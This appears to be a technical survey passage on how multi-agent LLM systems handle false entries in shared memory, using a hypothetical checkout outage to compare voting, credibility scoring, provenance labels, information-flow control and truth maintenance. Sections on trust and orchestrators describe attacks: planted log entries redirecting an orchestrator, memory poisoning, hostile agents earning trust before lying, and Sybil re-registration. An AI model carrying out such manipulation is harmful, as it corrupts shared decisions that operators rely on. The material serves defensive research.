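Agents can make the same mistakes even if they don't read the same log, because their models may have learned the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three datasets, the largest covering 349 models, and found that two models often agreed when both were wrong. Related models agreed most, but two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a team of the best available models may be less diverse than its list of suppliers suggests.

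*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Consistency does not reliably expose these errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. All four missed six of the questions, and the models gave their shared wrong answers with high consistency. That comparison rests on only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant, so it is much weaker evidence than the other two studies.

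Adding agents to a majority vote eventually stops helping if the agents share misconceptions. Suppose each agent is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 agents would be right 99.6% of the time. But if half of each agent's errors are misconceptions that every agent shares, the vote can be right at most 90% of the time, however many agents take part.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes:

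effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of voters and ρ the average correlation between their errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of language model judges called *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By this formula, nine voters are worth two when ρ is about 0.44.

### Voting with faulty members

Engineers have long designed distributed computer systems that must reach decisions even when some machines may send false information. They call a fault Byzantine if the faulty machine can do anything, including sending different messages to different machines. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that, without signed messages, the working machines can be sure of agreeing only if the system has at least 3f + 1 machines, where f is the number of faulty ones.

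Three members are too few to tolerate one liar. Suppose A tells B "release" and tells C "certificate". When B and C compare messages, C reports that A said "certificate". B cannot tell whether A lied or C is misreporting A. With a fourth member, the honest members have enough reports to agree on one answer.

A log that nobody can alter removes much of this problem, since every agent reads the same entry. Honest agents then need only a majority to outvote f liars, so a group of 2f + 1 is enough, provided the honest agents all give the right answer.

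Byzantine fault tolerance does not supply that right answer. Agreement protocols settle which write comes first, but not which claim is true, as Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026) observe in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The four agents in the outage could have run such a protocol perfectly and still agreed on entry 1.

The guarantee also holds only if the number of faulty members stays within a limit. Separate machines seldom fail together, but four copies of one model that read the same planted text may all follow it, giving four faulty members to a team designed to tolerate one.

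### Inferring reliability from conflicts

A system may be able to estimate reliability even when nobody knows the right answers. Dragoni and Giorgini developed a method for this in their work on belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. Each source starts with a reliability, here the probability that everything it says is true. The method lists every combination of sources that might be reliable, rules out those whose members contradict each other, and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to 1. A source's new reliability is the total probability of the remaining combinations that include it.

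Suppose three agents each start at 0.8. Two blame the release and one blames the certificate. The combinations that remain are:

| Reliable sources | Probability before rescaling |
|---|---|
| Both agents that blame the release | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 |
| One agent only (three such cases) | 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.096 |
| None | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 |

These add up to 0.232. Each agent that blames the release now has a reliability of (0.128 + 0.032) / 0.232, or 69%. The agent that blames the certificate falls to 0.032 / 0.232, or 14%.

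The calculation treats the sources as independent, but in the outage they were not. The release agent blamed the release because it had read entry 1, so the method would penalise the one agent with the decisive evidence. A lower reliability estimate would then make that agent's next report easier to dismiss.

Database researchers use a related method called truth discovery, which estimates the reliability of sources and the truth of their claims together. Some versions also correct for copying. Two sources that share many unusual mistakes probably depend on each other, while shared correct answers are much weaker evidence of this. Jlassi and colleagues object that these methods recalculate everything at once, while a system with a live shared memory has to evaluate each write as it arrives.

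### Learning credibility from results

If something can judge finished answers, a system can reward the agents that contributed to good ones. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) built such a system in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*. Every agent starts with a credibility score C, for example 0.5. After each question, a judge gives the team's answer a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution c. The score then changes to

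Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ × (1 + ηcr)

where η sets the speed of learning. A coordinator sees the scores when it combines the agents' answers into one.

The main tests used teams of five small models, two of them honest and three instructed to introduce subtle errors. Giving the coordinator the scores raised accuracy by 5 to 51 percentage points in nearly every combination of model, task and team arrangement, but lowered it by 7 points in one. In a test on mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy with the scores stayed near 31% as the number of hostile agents rose from one to four, while accuracy without them never exceeded 24%.

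On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary majority voting did better than the credibility scores, even when most of the agents were hostile. The honest agents sometimes persuaded the hostile ones to change to the correct answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers might not be so easily persuaded.

The larger problem is the judge, GPT-4o mini, which was a stronger model than any of the agents. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model replaced it, the accuracy of the best team on GSM8K fell by 54%. On 50 programming tasks, which even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, a single agent solved 32% before talking to the others, while the team with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that if a judge is good enough to make the scores accurate, it might be simpler to have the judge do the task.

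In the outage, the agents had no reliable judge when they had to choose a diagnosis. The first clear feedback came when the rollback failed. That was too late to prevent the rollback, but the system could still use the feedback to lower the database agent's score for next time.

### Why stated confidence fails

The easiest way to get credibility scores is to have agents rate their own entries, but this can go wrong. In Roitman's blackboard, the entry with the higher confidence wins, and the program listing, published in June 2026, sets the confidence to 1.0 if the writer does not state one. An entry with no stated confidence therefore beats any entry rated below 1.0.

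Suppose the database agent writes "the release" under "root cause" and states no confidence. The program treats the missing value as certainty and gives the entry 1.0. If the network agent then writes "the certificate" with an honest confidence of 0.9, the program refuses the entry and keeps no copy of it. This penalises the network agent for reporting doubt.

If the network agent had also left the confidence blank, its entry would have replaced the first, because the newer entry wins a tie. If all agents use the default, the result is therefore the same as in a system with no ratings. An agent that reads the board receives only the value, without the author or the confidence, so it cannot judge the entry for itself.

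The listing has no protection against a hostile agent either. It does not cap confidence at 1.0, so an attacker could write 2.0 and block every honest correction. The author's name is also just text that the caller supplies. Roitman offers the listing as a teaching example, but a developer who copied it would inherit these faults.

*SEPM* (2026) gives confidence a smaller role. The system ignores evidence with a confidence below 0.70, then ranks the rest by kind, with official state or direct observation first, followed by tool results, verified artifacts and agents' inferences. If the highest-ranking sources conflict, it requires a new observation. An inference alone cannot establish a fact about the outside world, however confident the agent is. Entry 1's diagnosis was an inference, so this system would have left it unresolved and requested another look at the database.

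### Judging evidence and track record together

Jlassi and colleagues ignore stated confidence altogether when two entries conflict. Their program, CRT, calculates a score for each entry:

Ψ = ⅓ (recency + evidence + trust)

Recency falls as an entry ages. The evidence score depends on the type of evidence and its relevance. A database record can score up to 0.90, a tool result up to 0.85, a document up to 0.75 and an agent's unsupported claim up to 0.30. Trust is the share of an agent's past claims in the same subject area that an outside check found correct, and a new agent starts at 0.5. If the scores of two conflicting entries differ by less than 0.05, CRT keeps both and leaves the conflict unresolved.

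Suppose CRT had compared the database agent's "root cause: the release", backed by a database record, with a network agent's "root cause: the certificate", backed by a tool result. If both entries were new, fully relevant and from agents with a trust of 0.5, they would score 0.80 and about 0.78, and CRT would keep both. If the database agent's trust were 0.6, CRT would choose the database agent's entry. The database record is genuine evidence of a shortage, but CRT does not test whether a shortage proves the diagnosis.

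In a synthetic test, CRT chose a wrong value over an available right one in 12.7% of the cases it decided, compared with 23.3% for a rule that always accepts the newest entry. CRT's error rate was 24.2% without trust and recency but 13.3% with trust alone, so much of the reduction came from using the agents' track records. However, CRT settled only 58% of cases, while the newest-entry rule settled 97%. Counting undecided cases as failures, CRT was right 40% of the time and the newest-entry rule 57%.

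In the second test in which Jlassi and colleagues could count wrong choices, CRT had no track records to draw on. The rate of wrong choices fell from 12.2% to 3.9%, but CRT decided only 21% of the questions. CRT therefore suits a memory in which a wrong entry does much more harm than an unanswered question.

Some conflicts do not require deciding which contributor to believe. *LatticeMind* (2026) separates disputes about facts from cases where two sound plans need the same resource. When plans compete for a resource, it keeps both visible and has the agents plan again.

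### Earning trust in order to abuse it

An attacker that builds a good record before lying can keep its credibility for a long time. In CRT, an agent with 200 correct claims out of 200 has a trust of 1, and one detected lie lowers it only to 0.995.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' formula can also be slow to respond when an agent starts giving bad answers. If each good answer raises an agent's score by 5% and each bad one lowers it by 5%, 14 good answers take it from 0.5 to 0.99. It then takes 14 bad answers, all of them detected, to bring the score back below 0.5. A designer could make losses larger than gains, but honest agents that make occasional mistakes would then lose credibility too.

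For high-stakes decisions, CRT uses a cautious estimate of trust that depends on how many claims an agent has made. An agent with a perfect record of n claims gets a score of n / (n + 3.84), so three correct claims give it 0.44 and 300 give it 0.99. This slows an attacker down but does not stop one who is willing to wait. Keeping a separate score for each subject helps more, because an attacker cannot build trust on easy coding questions and then use it on medical ones.

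Agents can also exploit the starting score given to newcomers. An agent whose score has fallen to 0.1 can rejoin under a new name and start at 0.5, unless the system controls who may register. In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many names and uses them to support each other's claims. CRT also moves the scores of inactive agents halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days. This reduces the effect of outdated praise, but it also lets an agent at 0.1 recover to 0.3 by staying silent for a month.

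An attacker might instead influence the outside check that decides which claims were correct. The attacker could then raise its own score or lower an honest agent's.

### Honest agents that relay planted text

An agent with a perfect record can still copy a false statement from a web page. The system then has two sources to judge: the agent, for reporting accurately, and the page, for being true. Suppose the agent reports what pages say with 99% accuracy, and the page has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. The entry's chance of being right is

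0.99 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.598

or about 60%. A system that used the agent's own score would put it at 99%.

The checklist in *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists the source, the writer and the supporting evidence as separate fields. CRT records the type of evidence but treats all sources of one type alike. A planted customer report could score 0.75 as a document, while an honest agent's unsupported warning that the report looked suspicious would score 0.30.

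Blaming the wrong party also does harm. If the system lowers the network agent's score because that agent relayed a false status page, it will give less weight to the agent's later finding about the certificate. An attacker could plant false text to discredit a useful agent.

An agent can lose even a good record of sources when it summarises its work. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes this in coding agents that condense a full context window.

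### Labels shown to the reader

If the record of an entry's origin survives, the software can show it to the agent reading the entry and let that agent decide whether to believe the entry. Argha's conference talk *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* is the original source of the widely repeated result that a warning that another agent had written the stored context, and that it might be out of date, reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. Argha's published summary does not specify the models, the number of trials or the kind of contamination. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your Agent's Memory Is a Software Supply Chain* (2026) calls the reduction large but the label "a terrible security boundary".

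If the notice cut the agents' reliance on entry 1 in the same proportion, R in the outage would fall from 2 to 0.75, and the error would tend to die out. A one-third chance of success is still enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The notice also applies to every entry another agent wrote, so it makes readers more cautious but doesn't help them decide which contributor to believe.

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested more specific labels on six models. Each acted as an office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports over 60 simulated sessions. The software marked the user's statements as trusted and anything the agent wrote after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted. All figures are percentages:

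| Model | Planted items that caused a wrong action, without labels | The same, with labels | Requests completed correctly without asking the user, no attacker or labels | The same, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 100 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 95 | 82 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 98 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
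| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 89 | 75 |

When the models could see both trusted and untrusted entries and used one, they chose a trusted entry in all 990 cases. When an action depended on untrusted entries alone, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku used them in none of 566 cases, while Llama used them in 347 of 349. How well the labels worked depended on how consistently the model acted on them, which an update to the model could change.

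The attacks were simple and did not adapt to the labels, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The labels also caused extra work when nobody was attacking. Legitimate suppliers send new account details by email, and the careful models asked the user about them. When the software later merged the user's answer with the untrusted entry, the merged entry became untrusted too, so the agent asked again. For Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user were about something the user had already supplied.

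Labelling entries by origin also does little against an honest mistake. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) points out that defences based on provenance assume an entry's origin is evidence of whether it is true. Entry 1 came from the team's own agent, which had examined the shop's database and read nothing an outsider wrote. Under Motwani's rules, its origin would not have marked it as untrusted.

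## Can limits on what agents read and do contain a bad entry?

A false entry does no harm while no agent reads it or acts on it. Hearsay-II kept the wrong phrase ARE REDDY on its blackboard with a rating of 91, but the scheduler worked on other phrases until the right sentence was complete. A system can therefore contain a bad entry by limiting what its agents read or act on, even if nobody has noticed that the entry is bad. Checks on new entries and credibility scores, by contrast, work only if they are accurate about the entry or its contributor. But limits imposed without knowing which entries are false also restrict the use of true ones.

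### Control decisions on a blackboard of their own

Hearsay-II's scheduler calculated priorities with a single complicated equation. Cohen explains in *The control of reasoning under uncertainty* (1987) that a programmer could not easily read the system's strategy from the equation's many settings or predict the effect of changing one. Cohen adds that a poor strategy can lead a diagnostician to fixate on the wrong disease, or to change focus so often that they never reach a diagnosis.

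Barbara Hayes-Roth, who is not the Hayes-Roth of the Hearsay-II papers, proposed a more open design in *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (1985). It treats choosing the next action as a problem to solve on a blackboard. Domain modules work on the task on one blackboard, and control modules use another to post and revise decisions about how to proceed.

BB1 is the system built on this design. Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, describe the cycle it repeats:

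1. Carry out the chosen action, which changes one of the two blackboards.
2. Add any newly triggered actions to the list of pending ones, and rate all of them against the current control plan.
3. Choose the action with the highest rating.

A control action can change the criteria that BB1 uses to rate every other action. Johnson and Hayes-Roth describe an example in PROTEAN, a BB1 program that models the shapes of proteins. At cycle 27, PROTEAN's highest-rated action was to position two helices relative to each other, but it could not run because one helix was not yet anchored. In response, a control module posted a decision to favour actions that would anchor that helix. PROTEAN anchored it at cycle 30, withdrew the decision at cycle 31 and ran the postponed action at cycle 34.

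The same mechanism could hold back the rollback in the outage. Suppose the rollback had the highest rating but could not run until an agent had found out what was holding the database connections. A control module would then post a decision to favour actions that could answer this question. Under Cohen's principle of efficiency, a system should never take an action that cannot change its belief in any hypothesis. This would rule out counting the connections again, because the release and the certificate would both explain a full database. The agent could instead list the programs that hold the connections, which would reveal the payment retries.

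Entry 1 would stay in the log throughout, and the control blackboard would show why the rollback was waiting. However, PROTEAN's trace includes no false hypothesis, so it shows that BB1 can revise its plan but not how well such revisions contain errors.

Lalanda's *Two complementary patterns to build multi-expert systems* describes the general form of the design, in which domain modules and control modules update separate stores. Control modules respond to the state of the problem, so a wrong hypothesis can still affect the control plan, but only through conditions a programmer wrote in advance.

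### An orchestrator that reads the log

An orchestrator that is a language model often lacks this protection. It reads the entries as text alongside its own instructions, so any sentence in the log might change what it does next. LbMAS's control unit, for example, reads the whole board before it selects agents. After reading entries 1 and 2, such an orchestrator might send the release agent to gather more evidence and never call the network agent. Someone could also plant an entry instructing it to skip the reviewer.

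Lin and colleagues describe an attack called MemMorph, which plants memories to influence which tool an agent selects. The attacker words these memories to survive rewriting and to match requests the agent is likely to receive. Orchestrators are probably vulnerable to similar attacks, because they choose agents much as agents choose tools. The damage could also be greater, because errors that start with a supervisor spread further than those that start with a worker.

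Recording the orchestrator's decisions in a separate store, as BB1 does, would let people inspect them, but a model that has read a contaminated log can still record a bad decision with a plausible reason.

A designer can instead use an ordinary program as the orchestrator, or show the model only fixed fields, such as which tasks are finished and what type of evidence each agent has. Planted sentences then could not reach the orchestrator. But an orchestrator that receives only "network check: finished" cannot detect that the certificate finding conflicts with entry 1.

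### Restricting readers and tools

Software can show each agent only the entries its role requires, which lowers r, the number of agents that read each wrong entry. Lin and colleagues include a version of this, principal-scoped retrieval, among their five requirements for governing memory. The software must check who is entitled to retrieve an entry, including a summary derived from entries that others wrote. They present this as a requirement to audit and do not measure how much it reduces harm.

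Restricting tools has been easier to measure. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while planted text tries to hijack them. In one defence, Tool Filter, the model discards every tool the task does not need before starting work. With GPT-4o, this reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20, half of them in banking. Such a filter cannot help when the attacker wants to misuse a tool the task requires, such as the one the repair agent needs to undo a release.

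The number of readers also tends to grow after an entry is stored. Ding and colleagues define an entry's scope as the users, tasks, tools, times or groups that may use it. Their rule of scope non-expansion means that a write to shared state may keep or narrow the scope but never silently widen it. If a new entry draws on entries with scopes S₁ to Sₙ, the rule can be expressed as

S(new) ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

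If agents A, B and C may read one entry and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. Someone with authority over access can let other agents read the summary, but only through an explicit decision.

In the outage, the log belongs to one incident, but the note "Checkout failure after a release: undo the release" would apply to every later incident. Under the rule, the software could not carry the note over to later incidents until somebody approved it, and that person might notice that the rollback had failed. The rule would not protect the four agents that could already read entry 1. It also becomes more restrictive with use, because a summary that draws on many entries may end up with no permitted readers.

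### Separate workspaces merged by one agent

Agents can also investigate in private and send their results to one agent, the only one that writes to the shared memory, as in Salemi and colleagues' system. This keeps the agents from copying each other's conclusions.

The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams solved more tasks when an orchestrator read all the work than when a final step joined the results without comparing them. So it seems the merging agent needs to compare the results, not just collect them. Even with an orchestrator, the teams did no better than a single agent.

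A merging agent can also do more with the other agents' observations than with their conclusions. It can connect "the payment provider rejected our certificate" with the full database, but it can do little with "payment errors are a side effect".

The drawbacks are that agents cannot steer each other away from pointless searches before the merge, and that the merging agent has to read any planted text in the results.

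### Labels that follow untrusted text

Information-flow control lets agents use untrusted text while limiting what that text can cause. The software labels each piece of data and passes the label on to whatever the agent derives from it. Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes it, a privileged model plans from the user's request, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content and returns values in a fixed format. The software records where each value came from and who may access it. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, object that CaMeL trusts the user's request completely and roughly doubles the number of model calls.

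FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. The basic policy permits a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it.

Under this policy, reading one email from a stranger could bar an ordinary agent from most further actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planning model and shows it a variable name instead. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the contents. It can also have a second model, which has no tools, read the text and put a summary in another variable.

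Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the text, such as whether an email requests a meeting. The design lets the planner see only a yes or no from the second model. A policy may allow this because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. In the outage, however, if the question were whether the release caused the failure, a false yes alone could trigger the rollback.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, leaving out the restricted yes-or-no answers because few of the tasks needed them. The percentages below are averages over AgentDojo's four settings:

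| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 60.6 | 51.9 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The zeros show that the checks work when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company would have to decide which fields to distrust before it knew where an attack would come from. They also did not count attacks that altered the text of an answer without affecting the agent's actions or leaking confidential data. For example, an email could still trick the second model into writing an empty summary. False statements can therefore get through if they don't change which tools the agent calls.

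FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent when there was no attack. Hiding the text accounted for 24 of those points, partly because GPT-4o confused variable names or failed to consult the second model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model of the time, hiding the text lowered task completion by only 6.3 points, so today's models would probably lose less than GPT-4o did.

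Even better models could not complete every task under this policy. Some of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. Hiding text can also lead an agent to decide on partial evidence. In one task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious by the amount alone, without looking at the hidden description, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

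Lin and colleagues point out that defences against prompt injection mostly operate within a single session. In a shared memory, the store would have to save each entry's label, and every summary would have to inherit the labels of its sources. A long-running log would soon contain something untrusted, and everything agents wrote after reading the log would then be untrusted too. Costa and colleagues describe one remedy: identify the inputs that influenced an answer and generate the answer again from those alone. The new answer may qualify for a less restrictive label.

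### Cutting off a suspect agent

The limits so far apply to every agent. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to find the agents that an attack has compromised and stop them from influencing the rest. After each round of discussion, its software represents the team as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links. A neural network, trained on recorded discussions in which the attackers were known, estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised. The software then blocks messages from the suspected agents in the next round, although they can still receive messages.

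In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a chain answered commonsense questions while some of them spread misinformation. The attack success rate started at 29.1%. After three rounds, it was 45.9% without the G-Safeguard defence and 27.5% with it. The defence stopped the misinformation from spreading but barely reduced the initial rate. Across the tests, it lowered the success rate by about 21 or 22 percentage points for prompt injection, 16 for memory poisoning and 13 for attacks through tools. It was less effective for some combinations of agents and attacks. For example, when Llama 3.1 agents in a chain faced tool attacks, the rate rose from 50.0% to 60.8% with the defence and to 69.6% without it.

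These figures come from teams under attack, so they do not measure how much work a team loses when the detector silences an honest agent. The detector learned from deliberate attacks and may not recognise an honest mistake such as entry 1. Agents that share a log have no direct links to cut, so the software would have to hide the suspect's entries from the other agents and deal with anything they had already written based on those entries.

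### What each limit would block in the outage

A limit helps in the outage if it restrains entry 1 without also restraining the evidence that could correct it:

| Limit | Effect on entry 1 | Effect on the certificate finding |
|---|---|---|
| Check required before the rollback | Stays in the log but cannot trigger the rollback | None |
| Views restricted by role | The release and network agents never see the diagnosis | The database agent cannot use it to correct entry 1 |
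| Separate workspaces | Only the merging agent reads it | Reported without influence from entry 1, but only at the merge |
| Labels | None, because the evidence came from the shop's own database | May be barred from steering repairs, because the evidence came from an outside service |
| Isolation of suspects | None, unless the detector flags the database agent | Lost if the detector flags the network agent |

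The labels could do the most harm here. They would let the wrong diagnosis through and could block the right one, which relies on a message from outside the shop, the payment provider's rejection of the certificate. The label would be correct, since an attacker could forge such a message. The team would need a way to confirm the finding, such as reading the expiry date on the shop's own copy of the certificate.

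A less obvious drawback of role restrictions is that an agent cannot notice a connection to something it is not allowed to read. The full explanation needs three facts: the certificate has expired, the checkout program retries each payment, and each retry holds a database connection. The network agent handles the first, the second appears in the code, and the third shows up in the database. A designer who knew in advance that these facts belonged together could give one agent access to all three, but people build shared memories largely because they do not know in advance which facts belong together.

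Requiring a check before the rollback avoids this problem because it restricts an action while still letting the agents read and correct each other. Tallam and Miller propose making such checks stricter the more harm an action could do. Reading data would need little checking, a change within the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and an irreversible action would need full checks and human approval. People are also less likely to approve requests without reading them if only risky actions need confirmation.

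Under this scheme, the repair agent could query the database freely but would need approval to restore the 13:45 backup. The three wrong entries would still spread through the log and waste the other agents' time. To reduce that waste without hiding the certificate, the team could share observations immediately but withhold diagnoses until every agent had recorded its own. The database agent would then have to post "the database has no free connections" separately from its guess about the release.

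## Can a wrong entry be withdrawn after others have built on it?

Suppose that after the rollback fails, the repair agent lists the programs holding database connections and finds that payment retries hold nearly all of them. The team now knows that entry 1 is wrong, but deleting it would leave entry 2 and the note for future incidents in place.

Lin and colleagues cite a study in which an agent repeatedly distilled its past work into reusable procedures, called skills, and some of the early skills were harmful. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the performance the agent had lost. Removing every later skill descended from them recovered more, but not all of it, and relied on perfect knowledge of which skills had come from which.

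Removing every descendant of entry 1 can also discard conclusions that have other support. Retraction means withdrawing an entry and only those conclusions that depend entirely on it. Researchers built programs called truth maintenance systems to do this in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Recorded reasons

Jon Doyle built the first general-purpose truth maintenance system in 1979. *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Mason, 1992) explains how it works with a problem solver. The problem solver draws conclusions and reports each one with its reasons. The truth maintenance system stores the reasons and works out which conclusions the problem solver may currently use. It treats every statement as a symbol, without interpreting its meaning.

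Each statement has a node, and each reason to believe the statement is a justification with one list of nodes that must be believed and another of nodes that must not be. A node is "in" if at least one of its justifications is valid, and "out" otherwise. A statement whose node is out is not necessarily false; the system just has no valid reason to believe it. A premise has a justification with two empty lists, so it is always in. An assumption holds only while certain other nodes are out.

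The outage log could contain these nodes:

| Node | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 13:50 release exhausts the database connections | X is out |
| B | The query changed in the release never gives its connections back | A is in |
| C | Raising the connection limit will not restore checkout | B and D are in; or, separately, E is in |
| D | At current traffic, a leak like that would fill any larger limit within minutes | Premise |
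| E | The payment provider is rejecting the shop's certificate | Premise |
| X | Something other than the release is holding the connections | None yet |

At first X is out, so A is in, and B and C are in as well. The repair agent's list then changes this:

1. The list gives X a valid justification, so X comes in.
2. A required X to be out and has no other justification, so A goes out.
3. The system checks every node whose justifications mention A. B has no other support, so B goes out.
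4. The system checks every node whose justifications mention B. C loses its first justification, but E is still in, so C stays in. Since C has not changed, nothing built on C needs checking.

The team stops looking for a leak in the query but still knows not to bother raising the limit. The system has deleted nothing, so if the list turned out to come from the wrong server, X would go out again and A and B would return without anyone having to derive them again.

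Entries 1 and 2 show why the system has to guard against circular support. The release agent wrote entry 2 because of entry 1, and a reader might then cite entry 2 as a reason to believe entry 1. If the system checked only that each entry had a supporter, both would still pass after the original evidence had gone, because each would support the other. The system must therefore find a non-circular chain of valid justifications that leads back to premises or to nodes that are out.

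Another kind of loop can keep the process from finishing. Suppose three agents, arranged in a circle, each record a finding that holds only while the next agent's finding is out. No combination of in and out labels satisfies all three, and Mason notes that Doyle's algorithm then runs forever.

When the problem solver reports that two believed statements contradict each other, the system traces both back to their underlying assumptions, withdraws one assumption, and records the combination so that it will not believe all of them together again. It chooses arbitrarily which assumption to withdraw, so if the team had recorded the certificate finding as an assumption, the system might have withdrawn that and kept the diagnosis.

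### Sets of assumptions

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so comparing two diagnoses means relabelling the nodes with each switch between them. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a version that can hold contradictory sets of beliefs at once. De Kleer needed this to find faults in electronic circuits. The program started from the assumption that each component worked and calculated what the measurements should be. When a prediction conflicted with a measurement, at least one of the assumptions behind it had to be false, which narrowed the fault to a few components.

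In this version, each node has a label that lists the sets of assumptions from which it follows. If a justification has m supporting nodes, the system builds new sets by choosing one set from the label of each and merging them:

S = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₘ

It does this for every possible choice and every justification, then removes any set that includes a known contradiction or contains another listed set. The finished label is therefore consistent and minimal. It is also sound, meaning that the node follows from each listed set, and complete, meaning that any consistent set of assumptions that supports the node contains at least one listed set.

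For the outage, let a be the assumption that the database agent's guess is right, d that the traffic figures are right, and e that the provider's rejection message is genuine. The labels are then:

| Node | Label | Holds without a? |
|---|---|---|
| A | {a} | No |
| B | {a} | No |
| C | {a, d} or {e} | Yes, through e |
| D | {d} | Yes |
| E | {e} | Yes |

To withdraw *a*, an agent ignores every set that includes it. B then has no sets left, while C still has {e}. The system does not have to trace links or relabel nodes, because it did that work when it built the labels.

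The labels also show when entries only seem to confirm each other. Entries 1 and 2 would both have the label {a}, so a reader could see that they amount to one piece of evidence.

De Kleer calls a contradictory set of assumptions a "nogood". Let l be the assumption that the repair agent's list of connections is accurate. A and X cannot both be true, so {a, l} is a nogood, and the system removes this set and every larger set containing it from all labels. The system does not have to decide whether the guess or the list is wrong. An agent that trusts the list can reason from l while another reasons from a, and both can still use anything that depends on neither.

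### The price of the bookkeeping

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets. Five assumptions give 32 sets, and a nogood of three assumptions rules out four of them. Forty assumptions give more than a trillion. Labels list only the smallest sets, so most programs stay far below that number, but they can still be slow. Mason helped build a program that interpreted seismic signals to verify a nuclear test ban. Its first truth maintenance system closely followed de Kleer's design and "ran like a snail", spending most of its time on dependency records until the team simplified them. A later hybrid that tracked only the views in use took less than a second on a task that the full method had not finished in 240 hours.

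An outage log with a few dozen entries would rarely be that demanding, and comparing small sets takes far less time than calling a language model. Recognising when two entries make the same claim is a harder problem for language model systems. De Kleer warns that many of the method's advantages disappear unless statements that are "the same" share a node. He leaves the matching to the problem solver. If one agent writes "root cause: the release" and another writes "the 13:50 deployment broke the database", a system that didn't match them would create two nodes, and withdrawing one would leave the other in place.

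### When several agents hold the beliefs

A single truth maintenance system can keep all its records in one place. When each agent has its own records, a withdrawal has to reach every agent that adopted the belief, and designers have disagreed about how much information the agents should share.

*Multiagent truth maintenance* (Huhns and Bridgeland, 1991) requires each agent's beliefs to be consistent and all agents to agree on the data they share. Its algorithm finds a state that meets both conditions if one exists, and otherwise reports failure. Malheiro, Jennings and Oliveira (1994) object that the algorithm takes too much computation for real-world use, can run into the unsatisfiable loops of Doyle's system, and lets a poorly informed agent overrule a better informed one. In the outage, the network agent might have had to give up its finding to agree with the database agent.

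Mason and Johnson extended the assumption-based method in 1989. Their agents sent each other conclusions along with their labels and the known nogoods, so an agent receiving a conclusion could check whether it already disbelieved any of the assumptions behind it. The agents could still reach different conclusions.

Malheiro and colleagues left out the labels to save time. In their system, an agent that derives a shared belief is responsible for revising it. If the agent stops believing it, it sends the new status to the agents that its own records list as interested. An agent with its own grounds for a belief does not give it up merely because another agent disagrees. When agents do disagree, two further rules apply:

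- If at least one agent has a reason to believe the statement, the others accept it.
- If any agent finds that the statement is part of a contradiction, it becomes false for everyone.

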